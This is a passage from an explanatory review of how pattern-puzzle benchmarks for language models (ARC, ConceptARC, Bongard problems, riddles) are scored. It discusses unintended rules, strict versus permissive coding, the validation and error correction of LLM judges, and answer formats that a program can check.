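Finally, a solver may not have used the rule it states. In this study the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, but the models gave both in a single response. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked newer models about the same rule in separate conversations. They looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program for a rule but then answered another question about it wrongly. On the public ARC puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's program only 21.1% of the time, so most of these mistakes did not come from applying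 the stated rule.

### What newer models do

A follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026), tested eight newer open-weight models, which anyone can run. It introduced 1,600 new puzzles based on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has ten test grids instead of the original three, to make it harder to succeed with a rule that works only by coincidence.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.17%. A benchmark with one grid per puzzle would have given it credit for many puzzles it could not solve consistently.

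These results don't show how often the model followed an unintended rule, because Mondorf and colleagues did not rate stated rules. Simple mistakes could also explain many of the failures. A solver who knows the intended rule but has a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. So it is unclear whether newer models state intended rules more often than o3 did.

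Mondorf and colleagues also checked for ambiguous puzzles before the test. A reviewer found that 6.2% of the puzzles had an inconsistent rule or demonstrations that did not determine the rule, and the team corrected them. After a second review of all 1,600 puzzles, they revised another four. These corrections make a second defensible answer less likely.

Beger and colleagues ran a small test of whether a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, still depended on the digits. They gave it the public ARC puzzles with the usual digits and with symbols such as "&" and "@" instead. In two runs, its accuracy was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. It also did worse with symbols on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

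The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the digits. The model may have relied on the digits' order, but it may instead have had trouble processing an unfamiliar notation. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would better separate these explanations, because the notation would stay the same.

### Whether to give credit

One argument for giving credit is that a solver who is told to find the rule behind a few examples has done the task by finding one that fits, because the examples and instructions don't include the author's intention. Stephen Downes, commenting on the study on a personal website, complains that such puzzles "expect you to discern the author's intent". This objection is strongest for the text version of ConceptARC. In a grid of digits, the order of the digits is as visible as the position of the shapes, and a solver may have no reason to think that only one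 of them matters.

Researchers who score strictly sometimes acknowledge that an unintended answer may also be valid. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) counts it as an error to replace the last letter with a literal "c", giving "gc", where people would generally follow a different rule, but it also says that "gc" "could also be considered correct".

Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), also argue against treating human strategies as the only good ones. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution lacks generality whenever it differs substantially from a person's. A model that had learned a general method of addition could add, even if people used another method. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is.

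This argument supports giving credit for some unintended rules but not others. Swapping the second and fourth letters works on any string of at least four letters, but Gemini's sorting rule gives a different result if someone recolours the shapes. A grader can tell the two kinds apart by applying a rule to new items, but someone still has to decide which new items are fair.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell describe an ARC puzzle for which two earlier projects each wrote a program to generate more examples. One program kept the three-by-three grids of the demonstrations, while the other extended the rule to wider grids. Both fit the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to expect the wider grids. Across the benchmark, accuracy fell to about 3% when the researchers tested the models' own programs on examples from the broader set of generators. Testing for more generality can therefore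 also penalise a solver for not guessing what someone had in mind.

The argument against giving credit is that the test is meant to measure a particular ability. François Chollet created ARC to measure a humanlike form of intelligence. He designed the puzzles for solvers who think in terms of objects, numbers and basic geometry, and who prefer simple rules. If a model earns points with a rule about colour codes, its score goes up without showing that ability, and the test loses construct validity. Beger and colleagues add that people will find it easier to work with a system that uses concepts they understand, though they accept that unfamiliar strategies can be valuable elsewhere, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

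Beger and colleagues put unintended rules in a separate class instead of calling them wrong, because such rules "reflect a mismatch with the intended rules". This seems right, since the disagreement over whether to credit these rules is mostly about what the score should mean. An unintended rule that meets the written standard deserves credit if the benchmark is presented as measuring whether a model can find a rule that explains the examples, but not if it is presented as measuring whether a model finds the same abstractions as people. In the second case, the published score should be described that way. The PotARCin paper does this for its classification questions, which it describes as testing adherence to the intended rule.

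Designers can avoid part of the dispute by giving clearer instructions. In the text version of a grid puzzle, they could state that the digits stand for colours and that their numerical order means nothing. A grader could then fairly reject an answer that sorted by colour code, because the solver would have ignored the instructions.

### How much permissive coding changed the scores for riddles

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, scored the same answers both ways. They collected 30 riddles and wrote an altered version of each that looked similar but could be answered without a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The standard answer is that the horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

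Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people answered six questions each. The researchers planned to use strict coding, which accepts only the standard answer. While coding the data, they found that some riddles had other valid answers, so they added permissive coding, which also accepts listed alternatives that resolve the problem "in a logically valid way". In the cowboy riddle, the alternative is that he arrives at midnight on Sunday, stays the night and leaves that morning. In the riddle about three girls who share an umbrella and stay dry, the standard answer is that it isn't raining, and the alternative is that the umbrella is big.

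The choice made a large difference to people's scores on the genuine riddles.

| People's answers | Strict coding | Permissive coding | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine riddles | 36.7% | 50.5% | +13.8 |
| Altered riddles | 77.4% | 80.5% | +3.1 |

Of the answers to genuine riddles marked wrong under strict coding, more than a fifth were valid under permissive coding. The main finding was the same under both schemes: people did better on the altered riddles, and the models did better on the genuine ones, scoring 84.9% against 50.7% under permissive coding. But the gap between the two kinds of riddle was narrower under permissive coding. People's odds of a correct answer were about nine times higher on the altered riddles under strict coding and about five times higher under permissive coding. The models' odds were about 14 times higher on the genuine riddles under strict coding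 and about 11 times higher under permissive coding.

Strict coding also favours solvers who already know the standard answer. When the researchers gave each model the opening words of the genuine riddles, some models continued 43% of them almost word for word, and models that remembered more riddles also solved more. When testing people, the researchers excluded answers to riddles the participants already knew.

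The original plan called for strict coding, so it was important that the researchers publish both the strict and the permissive results, to show that their main finding did not come from changing the scoring rule after seeing the data. For permissive coding, they also recorded which listed answer each response matched, so anyone with the data can separate standard answers from accepted alternatives.

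Permissive coding in this study still meant checking answers against a list, and the list has gaps. For the riddle about keys and locks, it includes a piano and a keyboard but not a typewriter.

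## Using a language model as the judge

Large studies produce more answers than a few people can comfortably read. In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025) gave eight models 360 Bongard problems, prompted each model in seven ways, and used model judges to grade the 20,160 written answers.

### Two different jobs

A judge can decide either whether an answer means the same thing as a reference solution or whether the rule it proposes fits the puzzle.

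The first job is easier because the judge needs only two short texts and doesn't have to solve the puzzle or look at the pictures. But such a judge cannot recognise a different rule that also fits the pictures, such as the shorter rule for Bongard's problem 27.

A text-only judge can also accept a rule that doesn't fit the images. In one problem made from photographs, the left side shows women in white wedding dresses and the right side does not. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered that the women on the right wore colours other than white. The judges accepted this answer, but Małkiński and colleagues rejected it because one photograph on the right shows a woman in a white suit.

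The second job would catch both kinds of mistake, but only if the judge reads the pictures correctly. Małkiński and colleagues tested this ability by showing models a whole problem with a proposed rule and asking whether the rule was correct. They used the reference solution in one test and a rule from a different problem in the other. The table shows the results for Bongard's 100 classic problems and for Bongard-RWR, a set of 60 problems that express Bongard's concepts in photographs.

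| Model | Classic: correct rules accepted | Classic: wrong rules rejected | Photographs: correct rules accepted | Photographs: wrong rules rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 79% | 37% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 74% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 89% | 8% | 100% |
| Pixtral 12B | 92% | 27% | 97% | 15% |

Pixtral accepted almost everything, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected almost everything in the photographs. The wrong rules were also easy to reject because they came from unrelated problems. A rule that fits eleven of the twelve pictures would be much harder.

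*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness. Given the correct rule, the best of eight models sorted every picture correctly in only 30 of 100 problems. These models are now well out of date, and current ones probably read pictures much better. However, a judge may still misread the same picture as the solver, and then it will approve the solver's mistake.

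For number series, the second job is more practical, because the judge only has to do arithmetic. In the study by Ishikawa and colleagues, o3 rejected many of its own explanations this way.

### Building a judge for Bongard problems

Małkiński and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. These were also four of the eight models they tested. Each judge received the solver's answer and the reference rules for the two sides of the puzzle, and had to reply "OK" or "WRONG".

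The first prompt only described a Bongard problem and asked whether the answer matched the reference. All four judges gave the same verdict on 87% of answers, but when the researchers read some of the answers, they found that the judges had accepted too many. The judges were agreeing on wrong verdicts, which a measure of agreement can't detect.

The researchers then revised the prompt, using GPT-4o's answers to 20 problems outside the main test. They added two examples and a sentence requiring answers to strictly match the reference. Two of the four judges then rejected every answer. Replacing "strictly" with "logically" made the judges accept too many wrong answers again. In the final prompt, the researchers used both words, writing that the answer "has to strictly logically match the labels, as shown in examples".

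In both examples, the reference answer is that all the shapes on the left are small and all the shapes on the right are big. The prompt marks the first answer, that *one* of the shapes on the left is small, as wrong and the second, that *all* of them are small, as correct. The examples show the judge that a single word can change the rule.

The researchers also tried giving the judges the picture of the problem, but this made the results worse, so the final version used text only.

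With the final prompt, the four judges were still unanimous on 87% of answers, but they accepted far fewer answers than before. When they disagreed, the researchers accepted an answer if at least two of the four judges did, which worked better than requiring three. The next table shows how often different voting rules matched the researchers' own grading of GPT-4o's answers.

| Prompt | Judges who must accept | 100 classic problems | 20 photograph problems |
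| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | All four | 93% | 75% |
| First | Any one | 90% | 70% |
| First | At least two | 94% | 70% |
| Final | All four | 90% | 65% |
| Final | Any one | 96% | 85% |
| Final | At least two | 99% | 90% |

The prompt and the voting rule have to be chosen together. The final prompt made the "all four" rule less accurate and the "any one" rule more accurate, as expected if the individual judges had become stricter. Requiring only two votes made up for some of that strictness.

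### What the 99% figure leaves out

The 99% agreement is less impressive because GPT-4o got few of the classic problems right. The judges accepted 17 of its answers and the researchers accepted 18, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the researchers 82% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the researchers read only the answers that at least one judge had accepted, and assumed that the judges were right to reject the rest. The published figures suggest that they read about 20 to 30 of the 100 answers. If five of the unread answers were good, agreement would fall only to 94%, but the share of good answers that the judges accepted would fall from 17 out of 18 (94%) to 17 out of 23 (74%).

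The researchers justified the assumption by pointing out that the four models were better at rejecting wrong rules than at accepting correct ones. On the classic problems, this was true only of GPT-4 Turbo. Even where it is true, it doesn't show that a judge's rejections can be trusted, because a judge that rejects nearly everything will also reject nearly all wrong rules. To trust its rejections, we need to know that it rarely rejects good answers. In the photograph problems, GPT-4 Turbo rejected all 60 wrong rules and also 55 of the 60 correct ones.

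The 90% figure comes from only 20 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The 20 problems came from Bongard-OpenWorld, another set made from photographs, and were not part of the main test.

The three disagreements in the final check were all arguable. One was the wedding-dress problem. In another, the left side shows tunnels beneath a city, and GPT-4o described the pictures as "primarily indoors or underground". The researchers accepted this answer, but the judges rejected it. The third was Bongard's problem 85, which has three parts on the left and five on the right. GPT-4o wrote about lines instead of parts and said there were more than three on the right. The researchers accepted the answer but conceded that someone could call it incomplete.

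Thirty people attempted the 60 Bongard-RWR problems, and two human raters independently reviewed all their answers, a different process from the one used to grade the models' answers. The raters agreed on 94.5% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. That figure is a useful benchmark for a model judge, since we shouldn't expect a model to agree with a person much more often than another person does.

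### The judge in Bongard in Wonderland

Wüst and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-4o, to grade answers to Bongard's original 100 problems. They prompted it to check whether each answer conveyed the same underlying concept as the reference, even in different words. If an answer was only partly correct, the judge had to decide whether it conveyed enough of the intended rule.

The prompt also contained five examples, which settled some questions that the instructions left open:

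| Reference | Answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round outlined shapes; filled squares | White circles; black squares | Accept |
| Large shapes; small shapes | Circular shapes; irregular shapes | Reject |
| Square on top of circle; circle on top of square | Square top; square bottom | Accept |
| Circle; triangle | Circle; non-circle | Reject |
| Smooth contour figures; twisting contour figures | Smooth; jagged or zig-zag | Accept |

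The fourth example marks the negative rule "non-circle" as inadequate, although it is true of every triangle. Małkiński and colleagues' judges accepted a negative rule at least once, in a photograph problem with four parts on the left and five on the right, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the right side only as not having exactly four of anything. Researchers who borrow a judge prompt should read its examples carefully, because the examples are part of the scoring policy.

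To validate the judge, two experts independently graded 696 answers, some from people and some from models. The judge agreed with them on 91%. This check is much larger than the one by Małkiński and colleagues, but a single percentage for the whole sample doesn't show whether the judge graded each model's answers equally accurately, or models' answers as accurately as people's.

Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that many rules can fit one Bongard problem and that the judge "might misjudge technically correct rules". They defend the method by arguing that comparing answers with the reference "captures the pragmatics of Bongard's original rules". Like Depeweg and colleagues, they expect a good solver to work out which rule Bongard meant to convey.

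This is a reasonable defence of strict scoring, which measures how often a model finds Bongard's rule. It is a weaker defence of the judge's individual verdicts, because the rival rules for problems 27 and 49 are arguably valid. The 91% figure doesn't show whether those verdicts were right, because the experts may also have graded against Bongard's solutions, in which case they would have rejected the same rival rules.

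The judge's mistakes matter more when a model can propose several rules for each problem. In another of Wüst and colleagues' tests, a model proposed 20 and succeeded if the intended rule was among them. If a judge wrongly accepts just 2% of bad rules, and its mistakes are independent, a model that proposes 20 bad rules has a 33% chance of getting credit (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Wüst and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of three attempts, which reduces the chance to about 26%. Errors at that rate could still account for a large share of the 32 problems that LLaVA-OneVision, one of the weaker models, got credit for.

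### How judge error changes a score

An overall agreement rate combines two kinds of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how each affects the score.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.95) and wrongly accepts 12% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.88). These values are invented, but they would produce 91% agreement if 43% of the checked answers were good. If a model gets 40 of 100 puzzles right, the judge accepts 0.95 × 40 = 38 good answers and 0.12 × 60 = 7.2 bad ones, so the observed score is about 45%.

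Working backwards gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI's o1, the best model in Wüst and colleagues' main test, solved 43% of the problems according to the judge. With the invented values, its true rate would be (0.43 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.31 / 0.83, or about 37%.

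Gemini 1.5 Pro had an observed score of 8%. The same calculation gives an impossible score of (0.08 − 0.12) / 0.83, or about −5%. Even a model that gets everything wrong should score about 12% if the judge accepts 12% of bad answers. Unless Gemini's low score is due to chance, the invented values can't be right for Gemini, though they could still be right for o1.

The next table shows why a 91% agreement rate isn't enough to correct a score. The rows have different combinations of sensitivity and specificity, but all would give about 91% agreement on a sample in which 43% of answers were good.

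| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected score if observed is 43% | Corrected score if observed is 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 32% | −10% |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 37% | −5% |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | 41% | −1% |
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 47% | 4% |
| 0.79 | 1.00 | 54% | 10% |

Given the same headline figure, o1's true score could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 54%. Researchers could narrow this range a great deal by publishing how many disagreements were wrong acceptances and how many were wrong rejections.

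The direction of the error also depends on how well the tested model does. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.88, the judge raises true scores below about 71% and lowers those above it. On hard puzzles, most answers are bad, so wrong acceptances usually affect the score more than wrong rejections. The judge also makes differences between models look smaller. If two models' true scores are 10 points apart, their observed scores will be only 8.3 points apart.

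Correcting a score for the judge's errors makes it less precise. For one run of 100 puzzles, an observed score of 43% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The corrected score of 37% has a margin of about 12 points even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. If researchers estimate those rates from 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the margin is about 13 points, and with 25 of each it is about 16.

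Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1 so that the intervals contain only possible scores. This is sensible for presentation, but researchers should still look at the value before the cut-off, because reporting Gemini's −5% as zero would hide the evidence that the assumed error rates were wrong.

### Error rates can differ between models

A judge could easily make more mistakes with one model's answers than with another's. A strong model's wrong answers may be nearly right, such as "outline figures on a straight line" when the grader requires circles, while a weak model's may be unrelated to the reference. If so, the judge will accept more of the strong model's wrong answers.

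The negative score for Gemini doesn't prove that this happened, since the invented values may be wrong for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides better evidence from a different kind of test. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could measure the judges' errors for each model.

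Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Mistral Large, one of the judges, scored 0.38 on biology for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction uses one set of error rates for both models. The separate correction uses human-checked answers from each model.

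| Subject | Judge | True difference | No correction | Shared correction | Separate correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges put Qwen ahead. The shared correction made this error much worse, and its confidence intervals excluded the true answer. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead.

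The separate correction, a method called PPI++, starts from the score that people gave a sample of the model's answers and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on the full test differ from those on the sample. If the judge is poor, the method gives its verdicts little weight. PPI++ did best in this study, but it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even if the checked sample contains a different share of good answers from the full test. This is true only if the judge's error rates stay the same, so it doesn't contradict Fiedler's results. Researchers therefore need to check some answers from every model before they use one set of error rates for all of them.

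Fiedler's biology judges were unusually bad. A judge with a good reference solution should do much better, and the correction will magnify its errors far less. With the invented values above, Fiedler's measure of quality would be 0.83. Reversals of 30 points are therefore unlikely in a Bongard study, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between models could easily result from the judge's errors.

### Justifications and self-preference

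A judge may respond to features of an answer that have nothing to do with the rule. Lee and colleagues mention that length and style can influence a judge's verdict. For pattern puzzles, a confident explanation is probably the most troublesome feature. A solver can state a rule that fails on one picture and then describe at length how well it fits the others. A judge without the pictures cannot check the description.

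The simplest protection is to show the judge only the rule. Wüst and colleagues asked solvers to analyse the pictures step by step, but their judge prompt had space only for the two final rules. Małkiński and colleagues also removed the solver's intermediate work, but some final answers still contained supporting details. In one answer that the judges accepted, the solver described the objects on the left as triangular, then listed slices of cake and pizza, and boats with triangular sails. That answer may well have been right, but the list gave the judges evidence for it that they couldn't verify.

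Researchers can measure how a confident explanation affects the judge by giving it the same rule twice, once alone and once with the explanation. They should include rules they know are wrong. If the explanation makes the judge accept more of the wrong rules, they should remove explanations from all the answers before grading.

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers or those of closely related models. It could have affected both Bongard studies. Wüst and colleagues used GPT-4o as their only judge and also tested it. In the study by Małkiński and colleagues, an answer needed two votes to pass, and a tested model that was also a judge could cast one of them for its own answer.

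Neither study reports the judges' errors separately for each contestant, so we can't tell whether self-preference affected the scores. Fiedler's results are slightly reassuring. In biology, Gemma 4 did not overrate the older Gemma 3. It placed Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points when Gemma 3 was really ahead by 4.8, and Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either, made almost the same mistake. On Puzzling-Bench, changing the judge moved a model's score by at most 1.6 points. These two cases don't rule out self-preference in other judges.

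Comparing several judges can reveal bias toward one model's answers. Suppose judge A accepts 40% of model A's answers and 30% of model B's, while judge B accepts 36% of model A's and 32% of model B's. Both judges rate model A higher, but the gap is 10 points with judge A and 4 with judge B. This 6-point difference may mean that a judge is biased, but it doesn't show which one, so people need to grade the answers on which the two judges disagree.

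### Validating a judge when two verdicts are reasonable

Everything so far assumes that people can say which answers are good, but for a borderline answer, both "accept" and "reject" may be reasonable. A judge can then lose marks for a reasonable choice that differs from the human raters'.

Suppose people grade 100 answers, of which 60 are clear and 40 are borderline. They have to give each answer one verdict, and they reject all 40 borderline ones. Judge A grades all 60 clear answers correctly but accepts the borderline ones. Judge B gets 15 of the clear answers wrong but rejects the borderline ones.

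| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear answers judged correctly | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Same verdict as people on borderline answers | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agreement with people | 60% | 85% |
| Verdicts that are reasonable | 100% | 85% |

The usual measure favours judge B, even though every one of B's disagreements with people is a real mistake and none of A's is.

Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem in the work on raters' cutoffs discussed earlier. In the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the paper's method, which lets raters select every verdict they consider reasonable.

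An earlier case study shows how the choice of judge can go wrong. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on the toxicity of online comments. The original raters had to choose one answer and weren't asked which others were also reasonable, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The best judge depended on that share. If it was 30%, the judge chosen using the usual measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the same decisions as people on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small would have matched people on 84%. If it was zero, Claude matched people on 61% and Mistral Small on only 6%.

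For puzzles, forced choices still work well for judging whether a rule fits the pictures. Judging whether a fitting rule is reasonable is much closer to Guerdan and colleagues' case. Raters need the "maybe" option there, and when they use it, researchers should not count either verdict from the judge as an error.

In their simulations, adding such an option also reduced the number of ratings needed. Judges chosen with one rating per item and the extra option were as good as those chosen with three forced-choice ratings per item.

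### Checks to run before trusting a judge

Researchers should write and adjust the judge's prompt using puzzles that are not in the test, as Małkiński and colleagues did with their 20 extra problems. They should then keep the prompt and the version of the judge fixed.

Before the main test, researchers can try the judge on answers with known verdicts. These should include paraphrases of the reference, the correct rule with the two sides reversed, negative rules, disguised lists and any rival rules that came up in the pilot. A judge that accepts the reversed rule is probably matching words. A strict judge should reject known rivals, so researchers who want a lenient score need another way to give credit for them.

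After the test, people should grade a random sample of each model's answers, including answers that every judge rejected. They should use the puzzle and the written standard as well as the reference answer, so that they can spot both rules that differ from the reference but still fit the puzzle and rules that don't fit every picture. They should not see the judges' verdicts.

Having people check separate samples of the judge's accepted and rejected answers is efficient. Suppose the judge accepts 43% of a model's answers, and people find that 86% of the sampled acceptances and 5% of the sampled rejections are good. The estimated true score is 0.43 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.05, or about 40%. Ignoring the good answers among the rejections would lower the estimate to 37%. This calculation doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it can be done separately for each model.

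Researchers should report the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each model, with the number of answers checked. Fiedler adds that they should say whether and how they corrected a score, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval covers. If the judge is poor or its errors vary a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the best result.

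A language model judge may not be worthwhile on a small benchmark. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before people can get a more precise score by checking the judge than by spending the same effort grading the test themselves. Even then, the advantage assumes an almost unlimited supply of test answers. A single run of 100 Bongard problems produces only 100 answers per model, and two people can read them all.

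## Changing the task so that a program can check it

Many designers avoid the need for human raters or a model judge by changing the question so that a program can mark the answer without interpreting any wording. The solver might pick an option, say yes or no, sort a picture, fill in a grid or write code. Each of these changes removes part of the original task.

| Format | What a program can check | What the solver no longer has to do |
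| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose from listed rules | Which option the solver chose | Think of the rule |
| Accept or reject a proposed rule | Yes or no | Think of the rule |
| Sort new items | Which side the solver chose | State any rule |
| Produce an exact output | Every cell or number | State any rule |
| Write the rule as a program | What the program does with each item | Express the rule in ordinary language |
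| Use only certain rules | Whether the rule is allowed and fits | Work out what kind of rule to look for |

### Choosing from listed rules

Wüst and colleagues gave eight models Bongard's 100 problems in three formats. In the first, the models stated the rules in their own words and GPT-4o judged the answers. In the other two, they chose a pair of rules, one for each side, from a list. One format listed the solutions to all 100 problems, and the other listed ten solutions, including the right one. The table shows the average number of problems solved over three runs.

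| Model | Own words | 100 options | Ten options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

All eight models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between formats are more useful. The long list helped some models but not others, while the short list raised every score by at least 30 points. The short list also narrowed some gaps between models. Qwen2VL was 11 points behind GPT-4o when both answered in their own words, but 2 points behind with ten options.

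Lucky guesses explain little of the increase. If o1 had picked at random from the ten options whenever it could not state the rule, it would have solved about 49 problems, not 91. It must often have recognised the right rule or eliminated the wrong ones.

Problem 52 shows arrows pointing in the same direction on one side and in different directions on the other. A solver choosing from a list could pick the right option just because that option mentions arrows. o1 solved the problem in one of three attempts when it answered in its own words, one of three when it chose from the long list of options, and all three when it chose from the short list. We can't tell how often it worked out the difference between the sides and how often it picked the option that mentions arrows.

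The difficulty depends on which wrong options are offered, as well as on how many options there are. Małkiński and colleagues also tested InternVL 2.5 on the classic problems, and it chose the right rule from 16 options 70% of the time. In the study by Wüst and colleagues, it chose the right rule from ten options only 60% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and different wrong options.

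Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, ran a similar test on 5,400 problems that express Bongard's concepts in realistic generated images. The best of four models, again InternVL 2.5, chose the right rule 91% of the time from two options and 57% from 16. Guessing alone would give 50% and about 6%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

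which is 82% with two options and 54% with 16. The model therefore did worse with more options even after allowing for luck.

Pawlonka and colleagues took their wrong options from other problems and made sure that each expressed a different concept. This is sensible because several of Bongard's problems have the solution "triangles versus quadrangles", and a list containing it twice would have two right answers. But a wrong option about an unrelated concept is easy to eliminate. Closely related wrong options make a better test, provided the designer checks that each one fails on at least one picture.

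A well-made list settles disputes over rival rules. In problem 27, a solver who has found the rival rule, "more outline figures than circles", will not see it on the list and can still recognise the intended one. When o1 had to state the rule in its own words, it failed all three attempts, but it chose the right option twice from the long list and three times from the short one. Its failures may have been ordinary mistakes rather than rival rules.

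### Accepting or rejecting a proposed rule

A yes/no question is even easier to mark, but it can make a solver that tends to say yes look much better than it is. In the yes/no test by Małkiński and colleagues described earlier, Pixtral accepted the correct rule for 92 of the 100 classic problems but rejected the wrong one for only 27, which suggests such a bias. When asked to state the rule after seeing the whole puzzle, it solved only one problem.

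The designer can correct for this bias by giving credit only when the solver answers both questions about a problem correctly. The published totals don't show how often a model got both right, but they do limit the possible range. If Pixtral was right on 92 of 100 problems for one question and 27 for the other, it answered both correctly on at least 92 + 27 − 100 = 19 problems and at most 27.

| Model | Correct rule accepted | Wrong rule rejected | Both answers correct |
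| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 79 | 66–79 |
| Pixtral 12B | 92 | 27 | 19–27 |
| InternVL2-8B | 30 | 78 | 8–30 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 70 | 24 | 0–24 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 22 | 79 | 1–22 |

Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right for about 25 problems. Pixtral therefore did no better than guessing on this measure, although it had the highest acceptance rate. InternVL2 and Phi had the opposite bias and rejected most rules, right or wrong.

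This format can also give credit for a rule that the puzzle's author didn't intend. If the model is asked whether a rule separates the two sides, the correct answer is yes for any rule that does. The designer therefore has to check every proposed rule against every picture. Małkiński and colleagues checked that each of their wrong rules was distinct from the intended one, but a distinct rule can still separate the sides. This is unlikely when the rule comes from an unrelated problem, and more likely when the designer deliberately chooses a near miss.

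### Sorting new items

Another option is to show the solver the two groups and ask which one a new picture belongs to. This is the standard task in Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 problems whose pictures were drawn by programs. Bongard-OpenWorld uses the same task. Each of its 1,010 problems has six photographs that illustrate a concept and six that do not.

A test like this needs no human grading, but it depends on having every photograph in a problem. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) started with 200 Bongard-OpenWorld problems and could use only 44, because at least one photograph in each of the others failed to download or open. With two new photographs per problem, that left 88 answers to mark.

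Models can be much better at sorting pictures than at explaining what separates them. In the study by Małkiński and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly sorted both new photographs in 96 of 100 Bongard-OpenWorld problems. When it saw the whole puzzle and had to state the rule, the judges accepted only 10 of its answers. GPT-4o sorted 94 pairs correctly, and the judges accepted 40 of its rules. The judges may have been too strict. Claude did better when it described each photograph first, but its 53 accepted rules were still far below its sorting score.

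A model may be able to sort the pictures without finding the rule. Pawlonka and colleagues tested a simple program that converts each picture to a list of numbers representing its content. For each side, the program finds the picture least like the new one, then assigns the new picture to the side where that difference is smaller. They describe its performance as strong. A model could take a similar shortcut, and a grader could not tell from its answer.

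A solver can also state a rule without being able to apply it. Wüst and colleagues gave the models the correct rules and asked them to sort the twelve original pictures one at a time. In another task, each model suggested 20 possible rules for each problem. When o1 had to state the rule in its own words, it solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts (the 43 above is an average over the three runs). The next table shows how it did on those 44 problems in the other two tasks.

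| | Intended rule among the 20 | Intended rule not among the 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve pictures sorted correctly | 14 | 2 |
| At least one picture sorted wrongly | 26 | 2 |

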